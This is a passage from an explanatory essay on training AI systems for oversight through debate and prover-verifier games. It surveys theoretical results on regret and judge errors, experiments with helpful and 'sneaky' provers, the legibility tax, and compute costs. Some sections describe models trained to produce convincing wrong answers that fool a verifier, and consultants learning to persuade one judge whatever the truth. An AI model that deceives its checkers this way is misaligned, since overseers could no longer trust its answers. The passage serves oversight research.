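Lechner and colleagues give a small example in which rewarding each debater for winning goes wrong. The debate has a single question, and the proposer can choose between two arguments. If the proposer uses the decisive argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever the responder says, but if it uses the other, the judge adopts the responder's answer.

A useful responder contradicts the proposer every time. The proposer then wins only with the true answer and the decisive argument, and it loses 1.5 rounds on average before finding that combination. But suppose the developer requires only that the responder minimize its worst-case losses. In the worst case, the proposer is always right and the responder loses every round, so every responder meets this standard, even one that always agrees. One time in four, the proposer starts with the false answer and the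 weak argument. If the responder always agrees, the proposer wins and has no reason to change, so the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 rounds is at least 250.

A better score is *regret*. The responder's regret is its number of losses minus the number of rounds that no reply could have won. A proposer with the true answer and the right arguments can always win, so its regret is its number of losses. If no reply could have won a round, the answer was true. In every other round, one debater lost but could have won with better play, so the number of mistakes cannot exceed the sum of the two regrets.

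Ordinary self-play would probably avoid the trap in this example, because a responder that sometimes contradicts the proposer wins more often than one that never does. Regret is also hard to measure, because the developer would have to know which arguments had no good reply.

### Opposed and cooperating debaters

Using regret does not fully solve the problem. In another example, the judge reveals the true answer to one special question whatever the debaters say. The true answer to every other question is "no", but the proposer is sure to defend it successfully only if it chooses the right one of two arguments, and which one is right varies between questions without any pattern. On those questions, no proposer can guarantee losing less than half the time. A proposer that also guesses at random on the special question does no worse by this standard, so its strategy counts as optimal. If the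 special question comes up in every round, this proposer gives a false answer half the time and never improves, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

This is weaker than saying that opponents cannot learn. A proposer that remembered the answer to the special question would have the same worst-case regret and would make at most one mistake. A proposer can therefore learn under competition, though the score does not require it to.

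Assuming that the debaters cooperate also means assuming part of what oversight is meant to achieve. The cooperating debaters aim to give as few false answers as possible, but they never see which answers are false, and in practice the developer often doesn't know either. Lechner and colleagues suggest more research on training with cooperating agents. A developer would first need a reward that makes the agents cooperate in finding the truth rather than in pleasing the judge.

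### When the judge makes mistakes

A few wrong verdicts can cause many wrong answers. Suppose there are 40 possible arguments, and the true answer is "yes" if one of them persuades the judge and "no" if none does. The debaters can try two arguments per round. With a reliable judge, they can try all 40 in 20 rounds, and if they alternate between answering "yes" and "no", they make only 10 mistakes.

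Suppose the judge wrongly rejects the persuasive argument the first 100 times it comes up. The debaters then have to try each argument more than 100 times before they can rule it out. The proof by Lechner and colleagues implies that they will make about 1,000 mistakes in the first 4,000 rounds, whatever they do. That is an error rate of about 25 per cent, even though the judge is wrong in at most 2.5 per cent of those rounds.

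In general, k misjudged rounds can multiply the number of mistakes by about k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers, misjudged rounds only add to the total, which for the same figures would be 100 plus a small multiple of 42. Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy that keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16k times the debate learning dimension. It runs 4k copies of the best learner (400 in this example) and takes a majority vote on the answer.

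The example assumes that the judge's errors fall exactly where they do the most harm. Human errors usually don't, but a judge with a blind spot for one kind of argument would produce a similar pattern. Random errors also do damage if there are enough of them. In another construction, cooperating debaters with a reliable judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they answer. If the judge gets a third of the verdicts wrong at random, the verdicts carry no information and half of the answers are wrong.

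### Assuming a debater that finds the best reply

Earlier work on learning to debate assumed away much of the difficulty. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies repeated games with N possible moves, where each move is a whole speech. If speeches are 1,000 bits long, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible moves. Older learning methods take time proportional to N or more in each round, so they could not finish a single round.

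The method uses an *optimisation oracle*, which returns the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far. If the oracle adds random noise before choosing, the player's total regret after T rounds is of the order √(T × ln N), where N is the number of possible speeches. For 1,000-bit speeches, about 280,000 rounds would bring the average regret per round down to 0.05, ignoring constant factors. Without the noise, the number of rounds needed can grow with N rather than ln N.

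The method counts each call to the oracle as one unit of time, but finding the best reply among 10³⁰¹ speeches may take more computation than an honest debater can do. If the debater has to find one false claim among 970,299, the oracle does the search, and the method doesn't count the steps of that search. The method also assumes that the oracle has access to the judge's payoffs and that the equilibrium answer is the true one.

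### Prover-verifier games

Theory cannot settle how training behaves with real models, and the best measurements come from *prover-verifier games*, in which a strong model writes solutions and a weaker model learns to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. Anil and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021, proved that some versions of the game have better equilibria than others, and tested the game on toy problems.

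Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried the game on language models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old. The task was school mathematics. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct.
2. The prover practises in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.

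The next round's verifier then trains on the new sneaky solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again. A theorem links an equilibrium of this game to a prover that is always correct and convincing and a verifier that nobody can fool. But the theorem allows the prover to be any function, and Kirchner and colleagues have no guarantee that training neural networks will reach the equilibrium.

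In the main experiment, training worked about as hoped. The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find a convincing wrong solution. Separate attacks on the verifier confirmed the trend. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of three attacks after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the attacks kept working until round four.

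Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions that were easy for the small verifier to check were easy for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to say whether it was correct, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. Training the prover only to be correct made its solutions long and sometimes unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. When the prover was trained with the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds, and by the end they did as well as they had on the original model's solutions.

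People also found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge. That result comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Training with the game produced about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the model trained only to be correct.

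A loss of 20 percentage points would make a product hard to sell, so the tax counts against performance competitiveness even if the training is affordable. But Kirchner and colleagues thought their estimate might be too pessimistic, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way worked best and another could turn the result into a readable explanation.

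Kim and Lee built this version in 2026. They trained a solver only for accuracy, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a smaller verifier without changing the answers. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears, but the evidence is limited. Kim and Lee did not test the explanations on people. They note that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its poor score. Their models were small and old. Their verifier was about a fifth of the solver's size, and the gap between a person and a future AI system could be far larger.

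The translator also avoids some of the accuracy loss, but it requires extra computation. The solver and translator could each write up to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If their outputs are about equally long, producing a checkable answer takes roughly twice as many tokens as the solver's output alone. A developer could skip the translation when nobody needs to check the answer.

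A translator can explain only what is in the solver's written solution or what the translator can reconstruct. This is easy for school mathematics. But a strong model might reach an answer by a shortcut whose checkable version takes 970,299 steps. The translator would then have to supply those steps, and nobody has tested whether it could.

### Proofs for a fixed verifier

The verifier can be a fixed procedure defined by hand instead of a trained model. In *Models that prove their own correctness* (2024), Amit and colleagues trained *self-proving models*, which are language models that give an answer together with a proof that such a verifier can check.

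A fixed verifier makes training simpler because the developer doesn't need a sneaky prover or repeated rounds to strengthen the verifier. If the procedure is sound, a badly trained model will often fail to produce valid proofs, but it will rarely get a false claim accepted. The main drawback is the number of attempts needed. If one attempt in 1,000 passes at the start of training, the developer must generate about 1,000 proofs to get one successful example, and a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

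This approach requires a task whose rules someone can write down, so in the running example it could cover the vote counts but not the human judgements.

### What one training example takes

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael describe a training run in which two copies of an open model with eight billion parameters argued about short stories that the judge could not read. Each debate had two turns, and both sides spoke in each.

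To learn which speeches work, the model needs pairs of speeches for the same side at the same point in the debate. So one debater wrote two versions of each speech, which split the debate into separate branches. The counts below result from this procedure.

| Item | One training debate | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches written | 9 | 45,072 |
| Verdicts from the judge model | 4 | 20,032 |
| Pairs of speeches to learn from | 3 | 15,024 |
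| Human verdicts used to train the judge | none | 1,611 |

A debate without branches would have needed four speeches and one verdict. Branching requires much more computation in longer debates, because each turn doubles the number of branches. With ten turns, one training debate would take 3,069 speeches and 1,024 verdicts. A developer could branch at only a few points, but would learn less from each debate.

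The stories were more than 10,000 tokens long, so rereading the story for each speech means processing at least 450 million tokens. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, this takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or five hours on one chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Writing the speeches and updating the model take additional time. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published, so its share of the computation is unknown.

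The number of human labels did not grow with the number of debates, because people's verdicts were used only to train the judge. Arnesen and colleagues estimate that about 10 per cent of those verdicts may have been wrong. The debaters also started from 2,574 example speeches by people and GPT-4, so they did not have to learn to debate from scratch through self-play.

The debates in this run were short, and the honest side did not have to work through a large argument. The next table shows what the same 5,008 training debates would take if each covered the running example with two-thirds majorities, without branching and with one run per question.

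| Scheme | Model answers per debate | Model answers in training | Time at one second each | Verdicts in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | nearly 2 million | 9.7 billion | 310 years | 5,008 |
| Single prover with rewinding | 970,299 | 4.9 billion | 154 years | 1.8 million |
| Weighted sampling | 297 | 1.5 million | 17 days | 5,008 |

A developer with thousands of chips could manage any of these, but 5,008 debates is a small training run. The figure for weighted sampling also assumes that the model can answer each large subclaim in one call, which it may not be able to do at the start of training.

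Prover-verifier games, by contrast, add computation mainly by retraining the prover. Kirchner and colleagues returned the prover to its original state at the start of every round, so five rounds could take up to five times as much reinforcement learning as training for correctness alone. If computing supply grows fivefold a year, a fivefold increase would delay a developer by a year if it applied to all of the developer's work, or by about nine days if it applied to 1 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues give the sizes of their models only as ratios, so the price of their run can't be calculated. The game also needs a known correct answer for every training problem, and for hard questions, obtaining those answers could cost more than the computation.

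Developers have already used a similar method in large-scale training. Li and colleagues mention DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 training run for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. The developer must therefore generate at least two more texts for each proof before scoring it, and repeated sampling multiplies the number of proofs and of both kinds of criticism.

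### Signs that training is failing

Training can raise a model's win rate without making the model more honest. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Training raised the consultants' win rate from 36 to about 50 per cent but did not make the judge more accurate, which implies that the consultants improved about as much when arguing for false answers as for true ones.

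Debate did better. Training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, which means the honest side won 4 points more often against an equally trained opponent. A developer can track the honest side's win rate while giving both debaters more computation. If it falls, the extra computation helps lying more than refuting. It would be an especially bad sign if the dishonest side kept improving while the honest side did not.

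The verifier can also learn to recognise a prover's style instead of checking the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened when they tried a reward that put correctness ahead of being convincing. The helpful and sneaky provers developed noticeably different styles, and between the first and third rounds the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier, rather than more. A developer can test for this problem by training a very small model to guess whether the helpful or the sneaky prover wrote a solution. If the small model succeeds easily, the verifier may be relying on the same superficial clues.

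Training also depends on the gap in computation between prover and verifier. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause. If the result is general, a developer has to find a workable gap for each new model, which takes more training runs.

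The debaters' win rates with their own judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge. For the consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had apparently learned what persuaded one particular judge.

Developers should also check whether the honest side's extra work improves the judge's accuracy. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, although the second turn accounted for six of the nine speeches in each training debate. Letting the debaters answer each other raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points over showing the judge two independent cases. This may be because the debaters did not learn to refute each other or because the judge did not learn to use refutations.

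Most of these checks need questions with known answers. Developers have many such questions in school mathematics and reading comprehension, but few involve arguments long enough that both debaters could miss a flaw. Developers could make more of these by planting a single error in a long, correct derivation. They could then measure how much computation a trained honest debater needs to find the error.
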